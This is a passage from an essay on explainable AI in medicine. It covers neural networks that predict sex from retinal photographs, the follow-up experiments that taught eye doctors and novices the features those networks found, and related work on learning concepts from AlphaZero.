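Researchers have followed one such case from an unexplained network to a test on people. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell men's eyes from women's in photographs of the retina with an AUC of 97%, although eye doctors had never learned to see a difference. In a 2020 journal letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a later network by Korot and colleagues reached an AUC of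 93%, but the share of people it classified correctly fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Another later network, by Munk and colleagues, reached an AUC of 80%.

One way to explain the result is to start with what eye doctors can already measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a regression that predicted sex from the colour of the retina, the shape of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the course of the blood vessels. Its AUC was 77.9% for young adults. Women's retinas reflected more green and blue light, and their discs were more oval. On the squared scale, 77.9% corresponds to about 17% of the separation that Poplin's network achieved and 27% of Korot's, though the people in these studies differed. The regression doesn't show whether either network used the same features.

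In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) started instead from a network, which they trained to classify sex from only about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. It reached an AUC of 73% on new pictures from one source and 66% on pictures from another. They made heat maps with Guided Grad-CAM, a method that had failed Adebayo and colleagues' random-weights test. They also used a program to alter retinal photographs step by step to raise the network's "male" or "female" output. Thick tubes that looked like blood vessels appeared in the "male" versions, and the optic disc faded in the "female" versions.

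The researchers treated these pictures only as a source of ideas, which is why the weakness of the heat maps does little harm. They wrote down 14 measurable differences that the pictures suggested and tested them on 100 photographs the network had never processed. They retested nine on another 400, and five held up:

| Difference | d, first 100 pictures | d, next 400 pictures | AUC from the second d |
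|---|---|---|---|
| Men's vessels have more branching points and ends | 0.98 | 0.30 | 58% |
| Men's vessels have more branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 58% |
| The area around the optic disc is darker in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | 57% |
| Men's vessels are longer in total | 0.79 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Vessels cover more of the upper outer quarter in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | 55% |

The differences were considerably smaller in the second test, as one would expect when researchers retest only the most promising results from a small sample. The remaining evidence is a little weaker than it looks. The tests treated the 500 photographs as independent, although they came from only 367 patients. The published probabilities also match tests that count only differences in the predicted direction. That is legitimate because the team had fixed the directions beforehand, but if the tests had counted differences in either direction,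 the last two rows would miss the usual 5% threshold after correction for nine tests.

Together, the five features account for less than 41% of the network's squared separation. That figure, which corresponds to an AUC of about 65%, assumes that the features are independent, but three of them describe the same tree of vessels. The features are probably real differences between the sexes, but the researchers never tested whether the network's output depended on them, so they may not be what the network uses.

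### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the features to 26 eye doctors and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant saw a man's and a woman's retina side by side, 100 times, and tried to pick the man's. Before training, the doctors were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, no better than guessing. The training took about 15 minutes, starting with a short presentation of the features, followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown after each. Afterwards the doctors got 65.9% right and the others 66.2%.

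Because the task was to rank pairs, these percentages can be compared directly with an AUC. The trained participants came close to the network's 73%, and Delavari and colleagues think they may have learned everything there was to learn from the network. On the squared scale, however, their 66% is less than half of the separation behind 73% and only about 5% of that behind Poplin's 97%, so most of what the best network detects is still unexplained.

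It is also unclear what the participants learned from, because everyone received both the presentation and the practice. The 66% is about the most anyone could score using the five features if they were independent, and probably more than the features actually allow, so participants may have learned something from the practice pairs that nobody had described to them. Testing a group that practised with feedback but heard nothing about vessels or discs would show how much of the improvement depends on verbal descriptions.

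Delavari and colleagues compare their result with Biederman and Shiffrar's earlier research on telling male from female chicks, a task that people thought required years of experience. The hard part was finding a simple distinguishing feature. Once someone had found it, a short description was enough for novices to do as well as professionals. The retinal result is similar in that the doctors' experience gave them no advantage.

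The Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* describes a later network from the same group, which classifies sex from 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. The researchers matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity, so the network couldn't succeed by recognising that one sex was older or more ill. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* gives the medical reason for such work: if a disease looks different in men and women, doctors who know the signs for each could detect it earlier.

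There is evidence from chess that people can learn a concept that has no name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They chose concepts that seemed to go beyond what chess players already know, and so had no established terms. They taught each concept through positions in which it was important, rather than by defining it, and four top grandmasters got better at solving such positions. Four is a very small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions in general. Grandmasters also have a lifetime of chess knowledge to draw on, and nobody has comparable skill in reading politics from faces.

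A similar test for faces would use pairs of pictures that differ by one edit, found with a search like StylEx's. Participants would be told which picture in each pair the classifier scores as more liberal, but not what was changed, and would then judge unedited photographs of new people. If their choices began to agree with the classifier's scores, they would have learned something the classifier responds to, or something correlated with it. If they succeeded only on edited pictures, the difference might exist only in generated images, or it might be too small to see in a real face.
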